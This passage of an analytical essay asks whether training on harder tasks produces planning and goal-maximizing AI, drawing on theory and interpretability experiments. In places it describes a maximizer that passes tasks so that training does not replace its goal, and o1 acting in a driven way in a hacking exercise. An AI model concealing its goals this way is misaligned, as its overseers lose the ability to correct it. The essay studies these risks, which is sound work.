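As a made-up example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the last. With ten kinds of task, the best mix gives each kind about 100 bits, of which half a bit comes from search and the rest from habits. With 100 kinds, search supplies 5 of the 12.5 bits. With 1,000 kinds, it supplies all 10.

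In this model, harder tasks favour planners mainly when the tasks are also varied. With 100 kinds of task, habits alone can supply 10 bits for each, so if developers raise the requirement to 12 bits per task, only a system that searches can manage. With ten kinds of task, they could raise the requirement to 90 bits and habits would still be enough. This is why Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the range of tasks to make planners less likely.

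They acknowledge that the toy model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that each kind of task needs a completely different policy. But a check for an empty value fixes bugs in thousands of unrelated programs, so N may be far smaller than the number of tasks in a training set.

Their other argument is that a general method for finding routes takes less space to write out than every turn of the route through a long maze. If training is biased toward compact solutions, it might find the general method even when it only ever uses one maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, since it favours working out answers in advance and storing them.

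Training must also be able to produce a planner. It improves a model in small steps, and half a search algorithm may earn no more reward than none. This is probably a smaller obstacle for language models than for the systems of 2019, because language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and much of that text contains plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a system that learns to model people, who often search for good options, might reuse the same machinery for its own searching. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks can then strengthen planning ability that the model already has.

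### Obstacles on long tasks

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares of MIRI replied to people who took comfort in 2023 that language models didn't seem to want anything. He argued that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact. He defined "wanting" purely by behaviour: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

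Longer tasks contain more obstacles, and a system that drifts toward a new target at each one rarely reaches its original target. Suppose a system has a one in ten chance of permanently losing its original target at each obstacle. It would get past five obstacles with that target intact 59% of the time, but past fifty only 0.5% of the time. A system with a one in a hundred chance of losing its target at each obstacle would get past fifty about 60% of the time. This steadier system would have a moderate advantage on short tasks and earn nearly all of the reward the two systems collect on long ones.

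Soares wrote that the point seemed almost tautological, and under his definition it nearly is. That makes it hard to refute but limits what it establishes. He accepts that a chess program "wants" checkmate in this sense if it wins however its opponent moves, even though it has nothing left to do once the game is over. His argument mostly supports persistence. It supports planning only because obstacles differ. A script that retries a failed download can overcome one kind of obstacle, but not a full disk or a deleted account. Soares also claimed, by his own account with even less argument, that the target a system sticks to need not be the one it was trained on. For example, people still pursue good meals and warm nights, which once served reproduction, even though they now use birth control.

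A critical review beneath the post accepts the connection but calls it obvious. The reviewer says that investors who complain that AI can't yet found and run a company want the same trait that people worried about safety are relieved it lacks. If so, developers who buy longer tasks are getting persistence, whether or not they think of it that way.

Some preliminary evidence links traits of this kind to success on harder work. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks, and measures them with simple generated tests. Models' scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at r = 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix. Three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything,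 which would produce high correlations even if adaptability didn't help models fix bugs. Fixing a single bug is also not an especially long task.

### Starting from research

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen ask what the most valuable work would require, considering research projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They call a task hard if it takes many actions, few sequences of actions succeed, people can describe the work only by its result, and it keeps producing new and varied obstacles. Baking a cake from exact instructions isn't hard in this sense, but someone who knows only that there should be a cake at the end has to work out the steps.

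Barnett and Gillen argue that a system can't have stored an answer to every obstacle in a hard project, because there could be arbitrarily many. It is more efficient to work out how to get past each obstacle when it appears. To recognise a good answer, the system must be able to tell which actions lead to the result. They conclude that its behaviour will be approximately "consequentialist", meaning that it can usually be accurately described as choosing actions for their outcomes.

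The number of possible obstacles matters less than it seems. Suppose a project has 30 stages, and at each stage exactly one of ten things goes wrong. The project can unfold in 10^30 ways, too many to memorize. But there are only 300 different obstacles, so 300 stored responses are enough if the right response to each obstacle never depends on the others. If it can depend on one other obstacle from a different stage, there are 43,500 pairs to consider, and larger combinations soon become too numerous to store. Stored responses therefore fail when obstacles interact or are truly new.

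The stronger reason to expect planners may be that harder tasks present new obstacles. During the Manhattan Project, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do calculations that are otherwise too complicated. No training set could have contained that skill before they invented it. A system that had to do equally original work would need to notice that it lacked a method and then develop one.

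Most training tasks are nothing like this. Barnett and Gillen grant in a footnote that some useful work, such as writing relatively simple code, lacks these properties, and that AI systems can easily be both safe and capable of doing it. Most tasks in the visible market for RL environments are much shorter and have a clear end point. The argument applies to the tasks the outer loop may be heading toward, and only weakly to those along the way. It also claims less than the maximizer argument, since Barnett and Gillen allow that such a system may give up on some obstacles and may have constraints on how it reaches its results.

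*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to MIRI's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies will keep pushing for systems that can solve bigger problems, and that this will make the systems more driven. It compares three medical goals. Curing Alzheimer's disease might require only some simple drug discoveries, and an AI with better intuitions about drugs than people have might find them. Curing cancer seems more likely to require deep understanding of large areas of biology. Curing ageing, according to the supplement, would surely take a dogged and strategic system.

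The supplement gives one example from an actual model, OpenAI's o1, which behaved in a driven way in a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking skill, although OpenAI had trained it to solve general puzzles and not to hack. This fits the argument, but it is a single incident that doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from harder puzzles and how much was already there. The medical examples are guesses about what cures will require, as the supplement partly acknowledges. They do show that the case for planning gets stronger only as the goals move beyond what anyone knows how to do.

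### When the habits run out

Thane Ruthenis makes a stronger claim in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, that sufficiently varied training produces a system that represents the training target and explicitly pursues it. He agrees that planning is slow and that habits often do just as well. A calculator needs no goals to do arithmetic. But any collection of habits works toward something that only resembles the target, and in a varied enough set of environments there will be at least one where the two come apart. Only explicit pursuit of the target, he argues, would work everywhere. (He also argues that the system would pursue it at the expense of everything else, which is a separate step.)

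His example is a boat-racing game. An agent could learn steering habits for one course, but then the developers turn the boat into a spaceship, change the rules, or ask the agent to win by designing the fastest ship or training the best pilot. Steering habits are useless in some of these versions. Every version requires winning, so the agent must work out what winning means this time and how to do it. With this much variety, his argument about limited memory applies, and training has to build a generator of new heuristics.

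A critic in the discussion answers that this argument risks being true by definition. If a training run produces a highly competent agent that doesn't pursue the target, a defender can always reply that the environments weren't varied enough or that training didn't select hard enough. But if "hard enough" means "hard enough to produce an agent that pursues the target", then no result could count against the claim, and we can't use it to predict the outcome of any particular training run.

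The version about memory is easier to test in principle. A researcher could state in advance how many habits a set of environments requires and how many a model can hold, then check whether planning appears when the first number exceeds the second. Nobody knows how to count habits in a large language model, but researchers could approximate the count in small artificial environments.

The critic accepts that a capable agent must adapt to new situations but disputes where the generator would sit in the agent. An agent made mostly of habits could have a habit of planning deliberately in unfamiliar situations. It could store the resulting heuristics and carry on as before. Similarly, when a road is closed, people stop driving on autopilot, work out another route, and don't think about it again the next morning. Harder and more varied tasks would also select for this kind of planning, but planning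 would remain a tool the agent uses occasionally.

Selection also works only on behaviour the agent tries. In the original boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, an agent could learn to circle in a lagoon and collect points there. Each lap reinforces the circling, so the agent seldom reaches the finish or gets rewarded for racing. Ruthenis replies that developers who want general ability will also encourage exploration, which makes such traps less likely. That seems right, but it means variety alone isn't enough.

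### A world model is not yet a goal

A theorem supports part of the case with fewer assumptions about how training works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough long tasks must have learned a "world model", an estimate of how likely a given action in a given state is to lead to each possible next state.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state fully, can get from any state to any other, and always has at least two actions available, and the probabilities never change. A person gives the agent a goal, which may consist of up to n subgoals in sequence or a choice between such sequences. On every goal of this kind, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer who watches only its choices can then estimate any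 transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a true probability of 50% and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error falls from 0.37 when n is 5 to 0.11 when n is 50 and 0.03 when n is 500. An agent therefore needs more accurate knowledge to be competent at longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot has a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. Before pushing it 100 times, the robot chooses between action A, which succeeds if the door opens at most 40 times, and action B, which succeeds if it opens more often than that. A competent robot chooses A. As an observer lowers the threshold, the robot switches to B at about 30, which reveals how often the door opens. The robot couldn't choose well at every threshold unless its policy somehow contained that number.

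Richens and colleagues proved the opposite for goals that the agent must reach with its next action: an agent can be optimal at all of them while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. This fits the idea that length matters more than other kinds of difficulty. They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

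*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can't fully see. This makes it more applicable to language models, which sample their words and rarely know everything about the computer they are working on. The result for random agents requires δ to be below one half, so it covers only those that succeed at least about half as often as the best possible agent. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem requires an agent to be good only at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set than all goals of a given length.

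An agent can have a world model without using it to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it. In principle, somebody could work out the best action for every goal and situation, store them all in a table, and build an agent that looks up the answer. The theorem would apply to this agent, although the agent never compares two futures. In practice, the table would be too large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, according to Cifuentes. The theorem is therefore more persuasive when combined with Hubinger and colleagues' point about compact solutions. An agent that handles long goals must carry the information but can't store it as a list of answers, so the obvious alternative is to compute actions when needed.

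The theorem also implies nothing about what the agent wants, because the agent pursues whichever goal it is given. As Richens and colleagues note, an accurate model can help with any well-defined objective. "Fix this bug and stop" is one such objective. Even if hard tasks guaranteed accurate world models, and accurate models guaranteed planning, the planner could still have a bounded goal.

### Other ways to pass a hard task

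Some tasks are hard only because they require rare knowledge, such as an obscure shipping law, and planning can't replace that knowledge. Suppose half of the hard bugs in the coding example are hard only because they involve a little-known software library. Once training has taught the model the library, planning and the heuristic do equally well on those bugs, so the average gap falls from 0.35 to 0.175 and the slope falls from 0.0315 to about 0.016.

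Better intuition can also replace planning, as the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concedes in discussing Alzheimer's disease. Planning may itself produce that intuition. When a model fixes a bug by comparing several options, training strengthens both the comparison and the fix. After enough similar bugs, the model may write the fix without comparing options, and a length penalty would reward it for doing so. In that case, hard tasks would favour planning only until they became familiar, and then they would favour habits.

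A long task can sometimes be split into short ones. Soares gave the example of writing a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, which is much easier if the writer decides on the later events first, writes them down, and adds hints to each chapter as it comes. The model may need no plan of its own if a person or a fixed program divides the work, but if the model has to divide it, it still has to plan, just at an earlier stage.

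Checks between the parts of a job can partly replace persistence. If a job has 100 parts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job 37% of the time. Suppose a program tests each part and gives the model one more try when a part fails. If the second try is as reliable as the first, the model completes the job 99% of the time, without being any more committed to the overall goal. This works for jobs such as converting 100 files to a new format, where each part has its own test, but less well for research, where an early mistake may look correct until much later.

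How much harder tasks favour planners therefore depends largely on how quickly habits catch up with each new set of tasks. Suppose the heuristic's pass rate on the hard bugs climbs steadily from 5% to 40% over 30 days, while the planner's stays at 40%. By the end of the month, training no longer favours planning. If the developer brings in new bugs every week and the heuristic starts again from 5% each time, the planner's lead never falls below about 27 percentage points. But the heuristic starts again from 5% only if its old habits can't handle the new bugs. If the new bugs are just longer versions of the old ones, or need only another fact, the habits carry over and frequent replacement does much less to favour planners.

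## What do experiments show about planning learned on hard tasks?

Experiments can partly answer how quickly habits catch up with planning, and many of the informative ones use puzzles and board games. Their rules are known, a program can generate thousands of new problems, and some of the networks that play well are small enough for researchers to work out what they compute.

### A planner that nobody built

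In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play this game by reinforcement learning. The best design, called DRC, has nothing specific to planning. It passes the board through three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels. Three designs whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved 84%, 57% and 56%.

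Guez and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use extra time, since a high score doesn't establish planning. When they forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Looking at the same board for longer wouldn't help an agent that only had a stored response to each board. A simpler network with memory showed no such gain.

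Guez and colleagues also varied the size of the network and the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the larger network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller one did 33.5 points worse. With only 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they trained on. Guez and colleagues think a large set contains enough easy levels for the agent to work up to the harder ones. This fits the arithmetic of silent groups, in which a model learns nothing from a task it never solves.

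To make harder levels, the team trained an agent until it solved about 95% of ordinary levels, then generated new ones and kept those it failed ten times in a row as the medium set. A stronger agent, trained on ordinary and medium levels, then filtered another batch of medium levels to produce the hard set. The team also trained agents on the medium levels to compare network designs, the best of which reached 94%, but that comparison didn't measure whether harder training produces more planning.

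### Finding the plan and changing it

Better evidence comes from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) recorded a DRC agent's activations over 3,000 games. For each square of the board, they noted which way the agent next pushed a box off it, if it ever did. They then trained a probe, a small classifier with only 160 parameters, to predict that direction from the activations at that square. It did far better than a probe that saw only the board, so the network itself must have worked out much of this information.

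The predicted pushes formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes a longer route replaced a blocked one. When the agent had to wait five steps, the routes became more accurate.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changed the agent's behaviour. They built levels with a short and a long way to finish. In the activations, they added the probe's signal for "never" along the short way and its signal for the correct direction at the start of the long way. An agent following this plan should then take the long way. When they edited the agent's own route in the third layer, it did so 99% of the time, compared with 28% for random edits of similar size. For a box's route, the figures were 81% and 4%. The evidence was weaker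 for box edits in the first layer, where the figures were 56% and 32%.

These levels were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran a similar test on the standard hard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. An edit sent a box in the intended new direction 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure was 82.5%. Many failures came from edits that would have left a box obviously stuck, which suggests the network also checks where a push leads. Edits to the agent's own route worked only 7% of the time by the first measure and 21% by the second, far less often than on the handmade levels. On hard levels, the agent's behavior seems to depend mostly on its plan for the boxes.

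Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. The plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. So training had taught it to accept a lower score in exchange for time to plan.

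This still leaves open whether the network plans by comparing several courses of action. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds complete plans side by side, scores them and takes the best, though they had low confidence in this result. In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the calculation in the same kind of network. Some of the network's weights encode how each action changes a position, and these weights extend routes from both ends. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can form. This suggests that the network predicts consequences and does a kind of backtracking, but revises one plan instead of ranking many.

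Both teams first found plans in agents trained only on the unfiltered levels, the easiest of the three sets. The planning therefore didn't depend on replacing mastered levels with harder ones. Sokoban's irreversible moves and a supply of 900,000 different levels may have been enough to produce it.

Harder levels did affect how long planning time remained useful. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of eight extra thinking steps throughout training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. It later levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the agent had become better at choosing when to stop and think. If so, the benefit may have shrunk because the agent was already taking the time it needed without being forced to, not because it was planning less.

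### Chess with the search switched off

Strong chess programs usually search before they choose a move, but in 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play without any external search, using evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network inside another program, Leela Chess Zero, also plays well with its search turned off. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek had it choose each move in a single pass, and it earned ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the chess site Lichess. This looks like intuition replacing planning, even in a game that seems to require planning.

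Even with the outside search turned off, the network might still look ahead within that single pass. Jenner and colleagues tested for this in Leela's network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They took puzzles with one clearly best line of play and made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that disrupted Leela's answer but barely affected a weaker network's. Then they copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Leela's answer suffered unusually badly when they did this at the square where the player's *next* move in the winning line would land, two half-moves later. Cutting a single connection that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move also hurt the answer. In a later replication by Sandmann and colleagues, a probe could predict the future move in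 up to 90% of solved puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) later found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*). How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

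Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not act on it. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move the network would have played after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not, although the usual signs of look-ahead were present. The correct moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but the network tended to play quiet moves. When the researchers weakened the preference for safe moves in its later layers, the network solved 72% of these puzzles. The same preference helps on puzzles it already solves. So a preference for certain kinds of moves can override a good plan, and evidence of planning isn't enough by itself to predict behaviour.

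Leela's look-ahead also has a different origin from the Sokoban agent's. Its developers train the network to match the moves that a search program favoured in games of self-play, so it may have learned some of its look-ahead by imitating that search. Leela is therefore weak evidence that reward on difficult tasks creates planning, though it is good evidence that a network can do some planning in a single forward pass.

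### When the long way doesn't fit

Language models allow a more direct test of what harder training tasks do. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of 20 symbols, with fixed rules for turning a symbol into a string and back. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. If the model applies one rule at a time, a difficulty-1 problem fits within this limit, a difficulty-2 problem takes one step too many, a difficulty-3 problem takes two too many, and so on. The training problems were 60% difficulty 1, 20% difficulty 2 and 20% difficulty 3, and the test went up to difficulty 5.

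Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 test problems at difficulties 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, then began to merge them. For example, if one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, the string *bae* takes two steps to become *a*, but the model learned to write the result in one. These merged steps overtook single ones after about 12,500 rounds of training, and the model reused most of them on later problems.

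The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so the model could also have passed by inventing false shortcuts. Training the model to copy its own successful attempts produced many of these shortcuts, while GRPO produced far fewer. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that copying a successful attempt also copies any false steps in it, whereas GRPO discourages steps more common in failures.

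Merged steps became common only if the model's earlier training had included chains of consecutive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps had much less effect.

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO training, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one gate at a time, and every solution used a valid merged step. It applied one shortcut that training had never required to 7 of 9 suitable circuits, but it never found another, structurally different one in 11 opportunities.

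A merged step is a heuristic. Training on the harder problems rewarded the model for compressing its work, because the token limit left no room for more deliberation. A developer who makes tasks harder by tightening the token limit could therefore get better heuristics, where a looser limit might have favoured search. The model may also plan which part of the string to reduce first, but the experiment didn't test for that.

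### A perfect score from a table

In studies of language models, *planning* often means only producing a correct sequence of steps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is a mathematical analysis of such a task by Wang, Shen and colleagues. The model gets a start and a target in a network of 100 points and must write out a path between them. They assume that the model's next step depends only on its current point and the target, and the small transformers they trained mostly behaved this way.

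If the model learns by imitating example paths, the best it can do is reproduce their frequencies:

P(next = k | t, c) = N(t, c, k) / Σ N(t, c, j),

where N counts how often the examples contain that combination and the sum runs over all possible next points j. If the examples go from c toward t through one point three times and through another once, the model learns to choose them 75% and 25% of the time. It learns nothing definite about combinations that never occur.

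Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise is the same as imitating the correct paths the model generates. Its advantage is that the model keeps finding new paths to learn from. Wang and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the chance that the model produces a wrong path between the training pairs falls to zero.

A model of this sort doesn't need to plan, because 100 points give at most 10,000 combinations of target and current point, and a table of next steps can cover them all. Reinforcement learning fills in the table better than imitation does. Larger problems can quickly have too many combinations for a table. In Blocksworld, the stacking puzzle the paper uses as an example, four different blocks can be arranged in 73 ways and ten blocks in almost 59 million.

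Wang and colleagues also find that the model's paths become less varied during training, even after it solves every training problem. That could weaken the outer loop, because a model that has settled on one route has fewer alternatives to try when a developer adds problems on which that route fails. Adding a KL penalty preserves variety but somewhat reduces accuracy.

### Plans in a larger language model

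Finding a plan inside a general-purpose language model is harder than finding one inside a Sokoban agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, could reach a goal square on grids of different sizes. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7×7 grids to 79% on 15×15 grids. It made no mistakes on open grids of any size, but only 67% of its moves in mazes were optimal. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

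Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, with the agent and the goal in approximately the right places. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the model's inaccurate map, so many failures look like errors about where things are and don't show that the model lacked a goal.

The evidence for plans is weaker. The best probe, using activations recorded before the model began its written reasoning, predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of cases, but it is a weak baseline because moves toward a fixed goal tend to repeat, which a probe could exploit. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy rose from 42% to 66% for the next move but fell for longer sequences. Altering the activations affected the model's behaviour only when the researchers changed all the layers together. This is less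 precise than in the Sokoban studies, where researchers could edit a particular part of a plan and watch the agent follow it.

The model also had habits that competed with its task. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. They varied the difficulty of the test but not of the training, so their results provide little evidence about the origin of the behavior they observed.

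### Search or better intuition?

The experiments suggest that hard tasks lead to search when stored answers are not enough and the system has room to compute. Sokoban meets both conditions because the levels are too varied to memorise, an early mistake can be permanent, and the agent can take extra steps for a small penalty. In the artificial language, the same few rules recur in every problem and the token limit discourages long solutions, so training produced shortcuts. On a fixed network of 100 points, a table of stored answers is enough.

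This pattern comes from comparing different systems, and none of these studies changed one condition at a time. It also oversimplifies chess, where look-ahead and habit both contribute to the same move and either can determine it. But it partly matches the theoretical case for planning, in that variety and irreversible mistakes seem to matter at least as much as the length of a task.

None of these studies changes the difficulty of training while holding everything else fixed, which would be the most useful experiment for the argument about the outer loop. Guez and colleagues separated the effects of network size and the number of levels, but not the effect of difficulty on planning. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied what the model had learned beforehand but kept the 60/20/20 mix fixed, so they can't tell whether easy problems alone would eventually have produced the same shortcuts.

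Sokoban would suit the missing experiment well, because the levels are public and the network studied by Taufeeque and colleagues has only 1.29 million parameters. Researchers could train identical copies on equal numbers of ordinary and medium levels, then compare how far ahead a probe can read the plan, how often an edit redirects it, and how much the agents gain from extra thinking time. They would also have to match how often the agents succeed, because an agent that fails most of its levels gets less useful reward from the same number of attempts. The medium levels may also favour planning across moves for a reason other than general difficulty, because the agent used to filter them had its memory reset at every move.

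## Does pressure to plan become pressure to maximize?

Suppose training on harder bugs works as the argument predicts, and the coding agent now plans on nearly every attempt. It could still be either a bounded planner, whose only goal is for this repository's tests to pass, or a maximizer, whose goal is ever more passing code. The maximizer would fix the bug as a means to its goal, because if it failed, training would change it and might replace that goal. Both agents would compare the same edits and submit the same one.

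Let p now stand for the share of planned attempts that serve the limitless goal. The slope has the same form as before:

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(R_maximizer − R_bounded).

If the maximizer and the bounded planner both pass 40% of the hard bugs, the bracket is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. Planning beat the heuristic by 35 points on these bugs, but the maximizer has no lead over the bounded planner because a pass/fail grader scores only the submitted code.

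Harder tasks can still make maximizers more common by making all planners more common. Suppose the agent uses the heuristic on 90% of attempts, plans for the bounded goal on 9% and plans for the limitless one on 1%. Under replicator dynamics, each kind of attempt spreads in proportion to its success, so the two kinds of planning, which succeed equally often, keep their ratio of nine to one. Once the heuristic has died out, 10% of attempts serve the limitless goal. That is a tenfold increase without any selection for maximizing, but it can happen only if some attempts serve the limitless goal at the start.

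When different goals earn the same reward, other influences determine the mix of goals. *The behavioral selection model* lists several. A vast number of long-term goals would lead an agent to perform well in training, while there are far fewer ways to want reward or something close to it, so an agent may be more likely to end up with a long-term goal. But an agent with a narrow goal works faster, because it doesn't have to reason about how passing a task serves a distant purpose. A long-term goal may also weaken if training never requires the agent to do anything except earn reward. A footnote adds that motivations vary in strength, so some agents try to maximize something while others only tend to get more of it than usual.

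### Stopping at 95%

Planners no longer earn the same reward if one is more careful than the other. Suppose one agent stops checking its fix when it is 95% sure that the tests will pass, and another keeps checking until it is 99% sure. If both judge their chances correctly, they earn an average of 0.95 and 0.99 per task, so training favours the careful agent by 0.04. But if the extra steps carry a penalty of 0.05, the careful agent earns 0.94, and training favours the one that stops earlier.

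Neither agent is a maximizer, since each stops checking once it is sure enough. An agent that wanted unlimited certainty would never stop checking, and reward does little to encourage that. Suppose each further check halves the chance of failure. Starting from 5%, the first check adds 0.025 to expected reward, the second 0.0125 and the third about 0.006. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, the best agent stops after two. With no penalty, every check still adds to expected reward, but after ten checks the fix fails only about once in 20,000 attempts. Training would then rarely include a failure that distinguishes an agent that stops after ten checks from one that continues.

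Longer tasks make care more valuable. In 100-part jobs like the one described earlier, an agent with 99% reliability on each part succeeds 37% of the time, while an agent with 95% reliability succeeds only 0.6% of the time. The gap of 0.36 is nine times as large as on a single task, so a penalty of 0.05 for the whole job no longer ranks the 99% agent below the 95% agent. If the developer moves on to jobs with 1,000 parts, the 99% agent almost always fails, while an agent with 99.99% reliability completes 90% of them.

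This partly supports the argument about the outer loop. Each time the jobs get longer, an agent with a fixed standard falls behind until the inner loop raises that standard, while an agent that always checks as much as its budget allows needs no adjustment. But an agent can also set its standard according to the length of the job. It would check each part of a 1,000-part job more carefully than it would check a single bug fix, and then stop. It would earn almost the same reward as the agent that always uses its full budget.

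### When the agent can't tell how much is enough

A bounded planner can do as well as a maximizer on any task where it knows how much is enough. The maximizer gains an advantage when developers set tasks where the bounded planner can't know this, or where no amount is enough.

The pressure to maximize is clearest when a score has no ceiling. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, an agent that stops once it reaches a three-minute target gets a lower score than one that uses its remaining budget to look for a faster method.

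Pass/fail grading can have the same effect if the developer hides the pass mark. Suppose a program passes only if its speed score beats a secret mark, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Each extra point up to 100 then raises the chance of earning the reward by one percentage point. Grading by rank, where only the best of several attempts succeeds, also rewards an agent for going beyond any fixed standard.

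Opponents that learn keep changing what an agent must do to win. An agent that gathers just enough resources to beat an opponent now may lose once that opponent improves. An agent that always gathers as much as it can has an advantage against such opponents, at least in games where more resources help.

Long episodes reward an agent for gathering resources early, but that alone doesn't favor maximizers over bounded planners. Suppose an agent can spend each day either producing goods or building tools. It starts at a speed of one unit a day, and each day of building adds a tenth of a unit to that speed. If it builds for the first k days of an n-day job, it produces (n − k)(1 + k/10) units. In a ten-day job, building never increases the total. In a 100-day job, the best plan is to build for 45 days, which yields about 300 units instead of 100. Now suppose the job is to produce 250 units in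 those 100 days. A bounded planner would also build tools, for at least 23 days, and would stop once it had made 250 units. Gathering resources can therefore be a sign of a long task rather than a limitless goal. Making more than 250 units earns more reward only if the grader scores the number of units produced.

In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Ruthenis expects scarcity to make training instil a drive to take every useful opportunity. The argument holds only if shortages come without warning, because an agent that can see it is short of something can gather more then. Even without warning, extra precautions soon add little. Suppose a job needs ten servers, and each server has a 10% chance of failing during the job. An agent with exactly ten finishes 35% of the time, rising to 89% with 12 servers and 99.8% with 15. With 20 it fails less than once in a million jobs, so wanting 1,000 would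 give an agent practically no advantage in training.

Most of the harder tasks that developers are known to buy give a maximizer no advantage over an agent that stops when the task is done. An agent that correctly answers a question about an obscure shipping law can't gain anything more. A legal document with 50 marking criteria is harder than one with five, but an agent that has met all 50 is finished. The same goes for a 1,000-hour project with a stated end product, though its length rewards more care and preparation. The kinds of difficulty that can turn pressure to plan into pressure to maximize are open-ended scores, hidden or relative pass marks, and opponents that learn. Even these reward an agent only for what it achieves before the episode ends. An agent trained on one-day speed contests might learn to want the fastest possible run that day without caring about later days.

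### Is ruthlessness the default?

Ruthenis also argues that any goal other than the training target would sometimes distract the agent, so training would remove it, at a rate that depends on how much it distracts. He expects training to move agents toward single-minded pursuit of the target, but accepts that they may stop halfway, as people did. If he is right, training is more likely to produce an agent that maximizes the training target and less likely to produce one that maximizes anything else. On a pass/fail task, though, the target can't go above 1. An agent that maximizes it might try to make a pass more certain beforehand, but it has nothing left to pursue once it passes.

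Ruthenis's critic argues that a smart enough agent with another goal would get through selection equally well. Ruthenis responds that every new training scenario adds information about the target, which training writes into the agent. The critic answers that training might write this information into the agent's picture of the world and leave its goals unchanged. An agent could know the grader's exact code without caring about the score for its own sake. The critic's position seems stronger, because knowing the target and wanting it can produce the same behaviour throughout training.

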